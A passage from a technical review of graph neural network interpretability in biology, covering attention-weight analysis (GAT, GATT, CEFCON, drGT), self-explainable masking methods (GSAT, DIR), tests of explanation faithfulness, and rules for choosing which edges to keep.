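Here $W$ is a learned matrix that all nodes share, $a$ is a learned vector, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The second formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. In this layer $N(i)$ includes node $i$ itself, so part of that total goes to the node's connection to itself. The layer then multiplies each message $W h_j$ by $\alpha_{ij}$, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function.

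Splitting $a$ into two halves, $a_1$ for the node and $a_2$ for its neighbour, exposes a limit of this design. The score becomes $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a_1^\top W h_i + a_2^\top W h_j)$. The first term is the same for all of node $i$'s neighbours, and LeakyReLU never reverses an order, so only the second term determines which neighbour ranks highest. If p53 outranks AKT as a neighbour of one gene, it outranks AKT for every gene that has both as neighbours. A later version, GATv2, takes $a$ outside the nonlinearity, in the notation of *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks* (2022):

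$$e_{ij} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W_q h_i + W_k h_j)$$

With this change, the order of neighbours can differ from node to node. Deng and colleagues interpret attention weights as context-dependent measures of an interaction's importance. In the original layer, the context can change the size of a weight but not which neighbour ranks first.

Most GATs also run several heads in each layer, each with its own $W$ and $a$. A two-layer model with four heads per layer has eight weights for each direction of each edge. To get a single score, researchers usually start by averaging over the heads. *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment* does this for graphs of brain activity, then removes the top 10% of edges to test whether the predictions depend on them. Some studies use only the last layer, while Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues averaged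 over all layers when they used attention as a baseline. Averaging can hide differences between heads, since weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two weights of 0.5. It also counts a head that sends tiny messages as much as one that sends large ones.

In *SHIELD*, Sehra, Ruf and colleagues (2026) also average attention over samples. Their graphs connect nearby cells in tissue images, and a one-layer GAT predicts labels such as whether a piece of liver is healthy, from a tumour's core or from its rim. They average the attention over all edges between two cell types, then over all graphs with the same label. They removed self-connections after seeing that these took a disproportionate share of the attention. Without self-connections, the weights of a cell's neighbours sum to 1 even if the neighbours carry no useful information.

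One of the main results is a high score between macrophages and MAIT cells, a type of T cell, although the two are seldom close together. But macrophages could score highly with any cell if they help to identify the tissue region, so the high score doesn't establish that this particular pair matters.

### CEFCON: gene regulatory networks from attention

*Deciphering driver regulators of cell fate decisions from single-cell transcriptomics data* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses attention to build a gene regulatory network for one cell lineage, such as blood stem cells that develop into red blood cells. Its method, CEFCON, starts from single-cell expression data from the lineage and a general network of gene interactions. It trains a two-layer attention network to distinguish the real data from a version with the expression profiles shuffled among the genes. CEFCON then uses the attention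 weights to decide which interactions belong in the lineage's network. The weights can't explain a prediction of cell fate, because the model never makes one.

CEFCON's attention score is the absolute cosine similarity between two genes' transformed expression profiles, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the neighbour's expression changes along the lineage. The absolute value removes the distinction between activation and repression, and Wang and colleagues later use expression correlations to label edges as one or the other. After training, CEFCON multiplies each attention weight by the number of neighbours of the node whose softmax produced it. It does this separately for incoming and outgoing edges, averages the two results, weights both layers equally, and keeps at most eight edges per gene on average.

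Wang and colleagues compared CEFCON's networks for seven lineages with ChIP-seq data, which record where proteins bind DNA. CEFCON's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a method ranks true edges above false ones, was 64% higher than that of the next-best method. But on mouse embryonic and blood stem cells, its top-ranked edges were about as precise as edges picked at random from the general network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reference networks being at least as dense as the general network, and they note that random picks from the general network were already fairly reliable. Because CEFCON takes that network as input, much of its accuracy comes from there.

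CEFCON also ranks genes by the total scaled attention on their edges and combines this ranking with an analysis of which genes could control the network. More than half of the top 20 genes for human embryonic stem cells appeared in reference sets of relevant genes. NANOG, SOX2 and POU5F1, three well-known regulators of these cells, ranked first, second and fifth. The full procedure also outperformed rankings by degree, so it did more than identify the largest hubs. These tests compare the results with biological evidence, which is appropriate for this use, but they don't measure whether the GNN's output depends on the edges that CEFCON kept. Binding near a gene also doesn't prove regulation.

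### drGT: genes ranked for each drug

In *drGT*, Inoue, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a graph of drugs, cell lines and genes to predict how cancer cell lines respond to drugs. The edges between drugs and genes are known drug targets from the DrugBank database. To interpret the model, they averaged attention across the final layer's heads and took the five genes with the highest attention for each drug. They did this for 976 drugs, using the model from one cross-validation fold, and got 4,880 drug–gene pairs.

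Of these pairs, 211 (4.3%) were known targets. The method recovered 36.9% of the 572 known targets, but the abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share of predicted links that match established targets. Picking five of the 2,489 genes at random for each drug would recover about one known target in total, so 211 is far above chance. But the known targets were already in the input graph. When computing the attention for this analysis, Inoue and colleagues gave known pairs an edge value of 1 and all other pairs 0.5, and the attention formula uses this value. The result therefore shows that attention can pick out edges already marked in the input, which is much easier than discovering a drug's target.

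The evidence is thinner for the 4,669 new pairs, meaning those that weren't known targets. For 182 of them, at least one PubMed abstract mentioned both the drug and the gene. The paper's abstract reports a support rate of 63.7%, or 2,436 of the 3,826 new pairs that a second model, DeepPurpose, could assess. For 2,263 of those 2,436 pairs, the only support is DeepPurpose's prediction of binding. Calculating the same rate for randomly chosen genes would show how much attention adds.

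Some individual results are more persuasive. The model linked vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, to the protein DDR2, and earlier laboratory work had found that the drug reduces DDR2's activity to below 30%. But the gene SLC43A3 ranked among the top five genes for four of the five kinase inhibitors that the paper examines in detail. These drugs may share biology involving the gene, or the gene's representation may produce high attention weights for many drugs. These comparisons don't test whether the predicted drug response would change if the gene's edge were missing.

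### Why a high weight can have little influence

Each node's attention weights sum to 1, so if we ignore self-connections, equal attention gives each edge a weight of 0.5 at a node with two neighbours and 0.005 at a node with 200. Even an edge with ten times the average weight at the node with 200 neighbours has a weight of only 0.05, far below 0.5. A single cutoff for the whole network therefore favours edges into nodes with few neighbours.

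An undirected edge can also have very different weights in its two directions. If a gene's only neighbour is a hub with 200 neighbours, the edge's weight is 1 at the gene and may be 0.005 at the hub. Sehra and colleagues relate such asymmetries to one-sided interactions between cells, though they acknowledge that normalisation contributes to them.

CEFCON multiplies attention weights by the node's degree, which partly fixes this problem because equal attention then gives each edge a weight of 1, whatever the degree. But the scaled weight can't exceed 2 at a node with two neighbours, while it could in principle reach 200 at a node with 200. Ranking edges by scaled weight may therefore favour those at hubs.

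A weight also says nothing about the size of the message it multiplies. Suppose a gene has two neighbours, A and B, and each message is a single number:

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Message | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |

B contributes more than five times as much as A with a ninth of the attention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) showed that attention weights alone can also mislead in Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, and proposed measuring the length of the weighted message vector instead. The equivalent for a GAT is the length of $\alpha_{ij} W h_j$. *Graph neural networks learn emergent tissue properties from spatial molecular profiles* takes a related approach. It uses attention to scale the matrix that produces the messages, and uses gradients to relate the result to the model's output.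 Length alone doesn't show how an edge affects the prediction, because a long message may have little effect on later layers or may lower the predicted class's score.

Deleting an edge from this example gives a different picture. When an edge disappears, the softmax shares its weight among the remaining edges. If $m_j$ is the deleted message and $\bar m$ is the weighted average of the others, the pooled value falls by

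$$\alpha_{ij}\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

The pooled value in the example is 0.59. Deleting B reduces it to 0.1, but deleting A raises it to 5, because B then gets all of the attention. A contributes little to the pooled value, but deleting it has a large effect, since A's weight keeps B's weight low. The formula also implies that deleting an edge with a weight of 0.9 has no effect if its message equals the average of the others. If all neighbours send the same message, the attention weights do not affect the pooled value.

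These calculations cover one layer. After the first layer, a neighbour's representation also contains information from its own neighbours, including the node that receives its message. A high second-layer weight on the edge from gene B to gene A could therefore reflect something about A itself, or about gene C, which is connected only to B. Sehra and colleagues used a single layer to avoid this problem, and a three-layer GAT was less accurate on their liver data.

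### GATT: following weights to the target node

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, correct for depth with a method called GATT. It uses a computation tree with the target node at its root. Each node's children are the nodes that send it messages, starting with the last layer at the root and moving back one layer at each level. An edge can occur several times in this tree. For each occurrence, GATT multiplies the edge's attention weight by the weights along the rest of the path to the root, then it adds up the products.

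Their example is a two-layer GAT with node 27 as the target and node 40 as one of its neighbours. The edge from 40 to 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. It also has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, after which the information passes through node 27's self-connection, which has a weight of 0.25. The GATT score is

$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

Plain averaging would give 0.575. Suppose an edge from a more distant node into node 40 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Plain averaging gives this edge 0.9 and ranks it first, while GATT gives it $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ and ranks it second. Plain averaging includes the distant edge's second-layer weight, which plays no part in the prediction for node 27 because the second layer's output at node 40 never reaches node 27.

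To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues selected 100 target nodes in each of seven datasets, mostly citation networks and none of them biological. They set the score $e_{ij}$ of one edge at a time to zero before the softmax, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They then calculated the correlation between these falls and the edge scores. The results for some of the three-layer models were:

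| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, plain averaging | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Arxiv | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Texas | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

For the original GAT, GATT's correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across all datasets and both depths tested, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for plain averaging. Both parts of the correction matter. On Cora with three layers, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.64 without the later weights, and to 0.69 when GATT averaged over an edge's occurrences instead of adding them.

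For GATv2, however, GATT's correlations were only 0.03 to 0.27. GATT did better at identifying which edges would change the predicted class, and generally outperformed averaging at that task too. The test may explain part of the weak correlation, because setting an edge's score to zero doesn't remove the edge. Since $\exp(0) = 1$, the edge keeps some weight, and if its original score was negative, its weight increases. LeakyReLU shrinks negative scores in the original GAT but not the final scores in GATv2, so these increases could be larger in GATv2.

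GATT needs no training and has no settings to tune, so anyone who already reports averaged attention could easily switch to it. But it uses only the attention weights, so it would still rank A above B in the earlier example.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Language-processing researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before there was much evidence from graphs. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested mainly recurrent networks, in which each word's representation already includes information from the surrounding words.

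Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was mostly below 0.5. For one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the model's output unchanged. But the correlation was much higher in simple models that process each word separately before averaging. On a task that classified types of anaemia from hospital notes, it was about 0.42 in the recurrent network and 0.81 in the simple model.

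Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights chosen by hand for one review don't come from a trained model. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, and that changing the weights proves nothing on a dataset where equal weights work as well as learned ones, because the model doesn't need attention there. On one news task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. For detecting diabetes in hospital notes, it was 0.775 with learned weights and 0.706 with equal ones.

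They then transferred the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with those of the recurrent network. Alternative weights, from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention, reached only 0.503. On the anaemia task, though, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals. The learned weights thus contain information about which words are useful, but removing a highly weighted word would not necessarily change the prediction.

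*Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still describes as contested the question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The most relevant results for graphs come from simple models that process each input separately before averaging. The first layer of a graph attention network (GAT) works in much the same way, but its later layers, like a recurrent network, use representations that already mix information from several inputs.

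### When attention is informative

Veličković and colleagues claimed only that analysing their model's attention weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability". Deng and colleagues go further, suggesting that in gene networks the weights may reflect how strongly different transcription factors regulate a gene. Training doesn't ensure this, because it favours any weights that improve the model's objective, and weighting a correlated gene can improve it just as much as weighting a regulator. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports this confusion of correlation with regulation in large models of single-cell data.

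The best evidence for reading attention as importance comes from models that concentrate it on a few neighbours. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) compared explainers on GNNs that coordinate groups of agents. When training included a penalty that pushed each node to concentrate its attention, the attention weights were the most faithful explanation tested. Without the penalty, GNNExplainer was more faithful. The model in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) learns sparse weights for pooling neighbours. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the highest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one. The effect was weaker but still significant on a second dataset.

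Such results may not hold for a new model. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, a study of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, found negative correlations between attention rankings and other measures of importance. Allemailem and colleagues recommend using attention to identify what to investigate further. Sehra and colleagues likewise describe their scores as a source of hypotheses and say the scores don't imply causal relationships.

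Attention is most trustworthy in a one-layer model with concentrated weights and messages that are similar in size but different in content. In deeper models, GATT is a better starting point than an average over layers. Comparing the model with a version that weights all neighbours equally, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for text, would show whether it needs attention. *Geometry-aware graph attention networks to explain single-cell chromatin states and gene expression* made a similar comparison between a GAT and a GCN, and found no statistical difference in classification performance or in the specificity and stability of their explanations. It chose the GAT because attention is "theoretically more reliable". But a GCN's coefficients depend only on node degree, so the result gives little reason to think that the GAT's learned weights identified interactions the classification depended on.

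## Masks trained together with the model

GNNExplainer and similar methods fit a mask to a model that learned from whole graphs and must now make predictions from fragments. A self-explainable GNN trains on masked graphs from the start. An extractor $e$ scores the edges or nodes of a graph, and a classifier $g$ makes its prediction from the high-scoring part:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The loss is the classification error plus a penalty on the mask, and gradient descent uses it to train the classifier and the mask generator together. The trained model then produces a mask with each new prediction, without a separate fitting step.

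*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) argues for joint training. A frozen model may do badly on a subgraph that contains all the evidence because it never trained on such small graphs, which gives the explainer misleading feedback. Fitting the explainer for longer can make its explanations worse. On Mutag, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, PGExplainer and GraphMask identified the relevant chemical groups well during the first 5 to 10 passes through the data. After that, their explanations got much worse while their loss kept falling, so someone who doesn't already know the right answers can't tell when to stop.

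### GSAT: a random mask with an information penalty

Miao and colleagues' alternative is Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT). As in PGExplainer, a small network scores each edge from the representations of its two nodes, and here the score is a probability $p_{uv}$. In each training pass, GSAT keeps the edge with that probability and otherwise drops it. The classifier, which shares its GNN with the extractor, predicts the label $y$ from the sampled graph. The loss is

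$$L = -\ln P(y \mid \text{sampled graph}) + \beta \sum_{uv} D(p_{uv}), \qquad D(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

where $D$ is the penalty for one edge and $r$ is a fixed number, 0.7 by default. The penalty is zero when $p_{uv} = r$. It rises to 0.36 at a probability of 1 and to 1.20 at a probability of 0, so dropping an edge for good costs more than always keeping it. An edge that doesn't help the classifier settles near 0.7, and its random absences limit how much information it can carry. If the classifier needs an edge, losing it in 30% of the passes is costly, so training pushes its probability towards 1.

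A GSAT score of 0.7 therefore means roughly that there is no evidence the edge is particularly important, and a cutoff of 0.5 could keep almost the whole graph. Miao and colleagues instead rank the edges by $p_{uv}$ and take the highest-ranked ones.

Dropping edges at random can also protect redundant edges. In the earlier example with two interchangeable edges, GNNExplainer's loss was lowest when the mask kept only one of them. With the same model held fixed and $\beta = 1$, GSAT's loss has a single minimum, where both edges have a probability of about 0.81, because each is useful when the other is missing. With $\beta = 0.1$ this protection disappears because the loss penalizes certainty less, so one edge ends up near 1 and the other stays near 0.7.

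Miao and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores ranked the known relevant edges. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant edge scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so random scores would give about 0.5. On Mutag, GSAT reached 0.996, while GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask reached 0.61 to 0.62. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, the mask barely reduced predictive performance. The classification AUC was 0.765 with GSAT and 0.767 for the same GNN without it.

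The advantage was smaller when the training data contained misleading patterns. In the synthetic Spurious-Motif graphs, a small motif determines the class, but each motif is usually attached to a particular kind of base. When that pairing appeared in 90% of the training graphs, GSAT's AUC was 0.720 and PGExplainer's was 0.723, with a GIN as the underlying model. A more expressive architecture raised GSAT's AUC to 0.887.

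Miao and colleagues also describe GSAT's interpretability as "guaranteed", on the basis of a theorem. Suppose every graph contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ that determines the label through an invertible function, apart from noise unrelated to the graph. Then $G_S^*$ maximises

$$I(G_S; Y) - \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Here $I$ is mutual information, and GSAT's loss is a tractable bound on this objective. Invertibility means that the label must also identify the subgraph, which amounts to one pattern per class. A disease that can arise from damage to any of several pathways doesn't fit this assumption. The theorem also shows only that the true pattern is a best solution, and there may be others.

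### DIR: a fixed share of the edges

In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter selection rule. Their method, DIR, scores each edge from the similarity of its two nodes' representations, keeps a fixed share of the edges, such as the top 40%, and makes the final prediction from those alone.

DIR discourages accidental associations by combining the selected part of one training graph with the leftover parts of others. It minimises both the mean and the variance of the loss across these combinations. Wu and colleagues call the selected part "causal", meaning that its relationship with the label stays stable when the rest of the graph changes, not that it causes anything in a cell.

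The fixed share also sets the size of the explanation in advance. In a network of 1,000 edges, DIR with a 40% share returns 400 edges, whether the relevant pathway has 10 or 600. On Spurious-Motif, Miao and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.78 for DIR when half of the training graphs had the misleading pairing, but 0.49 when 90% did.

### Why faithfulness seems guaranteed

In DIR, an edge outside the explanation can change the prediction even though it never reaches the final classifier. The extractor computes its scores from the whole graph, so that edge can affect which other edges the extractor selects. GSAT separates important from unimportant edges less cleanly, since unimportant edges keep a score of about 0.7.

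An early test found little evidence that training a mask with the model guarantees a faithful explanation in practice. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's output changed when they kept only the explanation, and did the same for random subgraphs of equal size. One of the models they tested, GISST, learns edge scores under a sparsity penalty. On molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, its explanations had an average unfaithfulness of 0.22, worse than the 0.15 for random subgraphs, although the results varied widely between runs. On a synthetic dataset, its explanations did better than random subgraphs, scoring 0.13 against 0.32.

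### Explanations that only encode the label

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, proved that a self-explainable GNN can be perfectly accurate while its explanations contain none of the evidence it uses. Their theorem relies on an anchor set, a group of nodes that occur in every graph, with one node assigned to each class. These nodes can't distinguish the classes, because they are always present. But an extractor can predict the label from the rest of the graph and then select the anchor node assigned to that label, so the classifier only has to recognise that node.

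Their example is a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, where the label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. In a graph with five blue and three red nodes, the extractor compares the two counts and selects the violet node, which the classifier has learned means 1. In a graph with five red and three blue nodes, the extractor selects the green node, which means 0. The predictions are always correct, but the explanations never include a red or blue node. The green and violet nodes could also swap roles without affecting accuracy, so a second model could be just as accurate and give the opposite explanations.

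The penalties meant to produce concise explanations favor this solution. When GSAT's penalty is applied to nodes with $r = 0.7$, selecting the violet node with certainty adds a penalty of $0.36\beta$, whereas selecting all eight red and blue nodes adds $2.85\beta$. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the anchor solution achieves the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT and four other designs, provided that the graph fully determines the label, every score is either at its maximum or at the uninformative baseline, and the explanation isn't empty.

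This is compatible with the theorem of Miao and colleagues. Under their assumptions and without label noise, the true pattern and an anchor both carry exactly the information in the label. Both therefore score $(1-\beta)H(Y)$ on the objective, so maximising it does not favour the true pattern over the anchor.

The theorem shows that such solutions exist but does not show that training will find them, so Azzolin and colleagues ran experiments on GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, a design that penalises the total size of the mask. They first deliberately trained the models to return uninformative nodes, and accuracy on four datasets fell by at most about two percentage points compared with ordinary training. They also produced models whose explanations were highly plausible but unfaithful, because the predictions relied on other features too.

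Similar explanations appeared in ordinary training, with settings chosen to favour sparse masks. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, SMGNN was 87% accurate while highlighting background pixels. On the coloured graphs, DIR was 98% accurate with a selection limited to 1% of the graph, and its explanations included green and violet nodes. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, because its selection size is fixed, but fixing the size didn't prevent such explanations. But GSAT correctly selected the digits in the image graphs, so the outcome depends on the model and the data.

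### Detecting these explanations with EST

The example shows how a faithfulness metric that makes only one kind of change to the graph can miss the problem. Deleting edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes, so the prediction stays the same. Deleting everything except the green node doesn't reveal the problem either, because the red and blue counts are then tied at zero and the extractor selects green again.

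Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation $R$ and considers every graph between $R$ and the full graph $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $f$ is the whole model, including the extractor. In the graph with five red and three blue nodes, removing three red nodes leaves a blue majority. The extractor then switches from green to violet and the prediction changes even though the green node is still there, so the green node alone was not sufficient.

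They tested EST and earlier metrics on the deliberately trained models, whose explanations are unfaithful by design. A perfect metric would reject all of them. Each metric could try up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. The average rejection rates for GSAT were:

| Change to the graph | Coloured graphs | Digit images | Mutagenic molecules | Film-review text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything outside the explanation | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
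| Remove the explanation | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Swap the rest with another graph's | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Remove random edges outside the explanation | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

EST was the most consistent metric, but it failed to reject many explanations in two of the four datasets. Across the three designs, it rejected 48% to 49% of explanations on the coloured graphs and 49% to 62% on the text. Trying more altered graphs raised its rejection rate to about 65%. On the coloured graphs, another metric, which alters the importance scores, rejected 50% of GSAT's explanations, about the same as EST, but only 5% of SMGNN's.

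EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because a partial graph may change the prediction merely by being unlike the training data. And it can't detect unnecessary edges. After ordinary training on the text data, GSAT selected entire graphs as explanations, and EST rejected none of them because there were no edges left to remove.

### Patients who share the same genes

Many patient classifiers use the same gene network for every patient and vary only the expression values. Azzolin and colleagues didn't test this kind of data, so we can only infer whether their theorem applies to it.

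If a gene counts as the same node whatever its expression, the condition holds trivially, because every graph contains every gene. An extractor could select GAPDH for patients and ACTB for healthy controls, both housekeeping genes that are active in most cells, and the classifier could infer the diagnosis from which gene it received. This requires a classifier that can tell the genes apart, for instance because each gene's features include an identifier. The same applies to edges, since every patient's graph contains the same ones.

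Azzolin and colleagues also prove an extended version of the theorem, in which the anchors can differ between graphs. This version is relevant when expression is the only feature, because the classifier may then be unable to identify a gene, and a gene with different values in two patients is not strictly the same node. Each class needs its own set of small subgraphs, the sets must not overlap, and every graph must contain a member of the set for its class. Expression data probably meet these conditions, because almost any sample has some very active genes and some nearly silent ones. The model could then select an active gene to signal "disease" and a silent one to signal "healthy".

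Real patient data could still make such a code harder to learn. The theorem allows the extractor to be any function of the graph, whereas a typical GNN extractor scores a gene using only information from nodes a few steps away. In a sparse pathway graph, this limit could prevent one gene from encoding the whole diagnosis, but in a dense interactome, three steps cover most of the network. Diagnoses are also noisy, so the best prediction is a probability, and a code with two genes can express only two values. But an extractor with thousands of genes could use different genes for different levels of confidence.

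The selected genes may have some relation to the disease, while the choice of genes also conveys information from the rest of the network. This mix seems more likely than a pure code. EST would be hard to interpret here because every patient in the training data has every gene, so removing genes creates graphs unlike any the model was trained on.

### Reapplying the model to its own explanation

Another test feeds the masked graph back into the model and checks whether it produces the same mask. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mask often changes. On four benchmarks with known answers, most of the changes were on unimportant edges, while the scores of important edges stayed fairly stable.

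Tai and colleagues treat self-consistency as a consequence of faithfulness, though two different masks can lead to the same prediction. They use self-consistency to improve trained models by freezing the GNN encoder and fine-tuning the extractor and classifier with a penalty on the difference between the first and second masks.

The masks differ because masking alters the messages that nodes receive, which changes their representations and therefore the edge scores. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some edges have a stable signal, for example from the features of their own nodes, while the scores of others depend mainly on their surroundings. As evidence, the paper shows that the scores of unimportant edges tend to change more when the scores of neighbouring edges change. With a strong size penalty, important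 edges also became sensitive to their surroundings, and accuracy on one synthetic dataset fell from 95–97% to 81%.

Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that a weak penalty leaves redundant edges in the explanation, which make explanations differ between models trained from different random seeds. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to remove redundant edges, but not so strong that the selected edges become uninformative.

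The 2026 study of why masks change also offers a correction that needs no retraining, called Self-Denoising. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\Big(0,\ \big(1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|\big)\, m^{(1)}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.45, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.7 both times. The correction improved the AUC against known answers in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4–6% to the computing time. The results for fidelity were mixed. Closer agreement with the known answers thus didn't always mean that the explanation better preserved the model's prediction.

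Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, repeat the process several times with GSAT and multiply the successive masks, so an edge's score cannot rise. For a GIN on Spurious-Motif with 90% misleading pairings, this raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.80. Accuracy stayed at about 44%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three classes. Too many rounds could reduce accuracy.

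A stable mask can still be unfaithful. In the coloured graphs, for example, the extractor's first explanation may be the green node alone. Applying the extractor again to that node returns the same node, so the explanation is self-consistent, even though the model made its original prediction by counting the red and blue nodes.

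## Thresholds and the selection of salient edges

All of these methods score every edge in the graph, but a readable figure can show a few dozen at most. Researchers therefore keep only the top-ranked edges, and the cutoff they choose affects which genes appear in the explanation subgraph and sometimes what the subgraph seems to show.

### Five ways to cut a ranking

Suppose an explainer scores the same ten edges for two patients. The first patient's scores are 0.92, 0.88, 0.61, 0.55, 0.52, 0.48, 0.30, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.05. The second patient's scores all lie between 0.45 and 0.47. Four common rules keep very different numbers of edges:

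| Rule | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Every edge above 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| The top 3 edges | 3 | 3 |
| The top 20% of edges | 2 | 2 |
| The fewest edges that hold 80% of the total score | 6 | 8 |

A fixed cut-off gives the second patient an empty explanation, which is reasonable when no edge stands out. But the rule makes sense only if a score of 0.5 means the same thing in every graph. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.config* calls this a "hard" threshold and sets the kept edges to 1 and the others to 0, so edges that scored 0.51 and 0.99 look the same in the output.

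A top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring edges, so it returns a subgraph of the expected size even for the second patient, whose top three edges score barely differently from the other seven. The rule suits a researcher who has the capacity to test k interactions in the laboratory, but it is appropriate only if k edges are worth showing. An example in the PyTorch Geometric documentation keeps the top ten. If the graph has ten edges or fewer, the function in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explanation* returns all of them, including any that scored zero. The library also stores an undirected interaction as two directed edges with separate scores, so ten edges may represent as few as five interactions. DIG has an option that gives both directions the same score, but it is off by default.

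A percentile rule keeps a fixed share of the edges, as if the relevant part of a network grew in proportion to the whole. The top 10% is 5 edges in a pathway with 50, but would be about 47,000 edges in the human network that Blumenthal and colleagues assembled.

Recurrence rules keep edges that rank highly in several trained models. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split the data into five parts, train five models that each leave out one part, and keep the edges that rank highly in, say, at least three of the five. This removes edges that ranked highly in one model by accident, but it can also remove real evidence when edges carry the same information. If two edges are interchangeable in this way and each model relies on one of them at random, a three-of-five rule will always keep exactly one, selected by chance. With three interchangeable edges, the rule keeps none of them 37%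 of the time, even though every model relied on one.

The last rule in the table uses cumulative mass. Wang, Campino and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding positive selection in Mycobacterium tuberculosis with phylogeny-guided graph attention models*, define the top-k attention mass as

$$\mathrm{TAM}(k) = \frac{\text{attention on the top fraction } k \text{ of edges}}{\text{attention on all edges}}$$

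Their graph links 1,000 samples of the tuberculosis bacterium that are close together in its family tree, and their model predicts whether natural selection favours a given mutation. For one mutation that causes resistance to the drug rifampicin, the top 10% of edges held 65.6% of the first layer's attention. They used this number to describe how concentrated the attention was. To select edges this way, one would choose a share of the attention, such as 80%, and keep the fewest edges that together hold it.

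A high attention mass doesn't require the model to have learned anything. Each node's attention weights sum to 1, so a node with fewer neighbours gives each one a larger weight on average. In a graph where 50 nodes have 2 neighbours each, another 50 have 50 each, and every node weights its neighbours equally, the 2,600 attention weights add up to 100. The top 10% are the 100 weights of 0.5 and 160 of the weights of 0.02, which hold 53% of the total. A figure such as 65.6% therefore needs to be compared with the figure for equal attention on the same graph.

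### What decides whether a mask value passes 0.5

A mask value looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1. In GNNExplainer, though, the penalties largely determine how many edges end up above 0.5. For one edge, let $g$ be the amount by which the cross-entropy falls per unit increase in the mask value $m$. Adding the forces of the size and entropy penalties given earlier, the net upward push on $m$ is

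$$g - \alpha + \frac{\beta}{|E|}\log\frac{m}{1-m}$$

The last term is zero at $m = 0.5$, so if an edge starts there, its $m$ rises when $g$ is greater than $\alpha$ and falls when $g$ is smaller.

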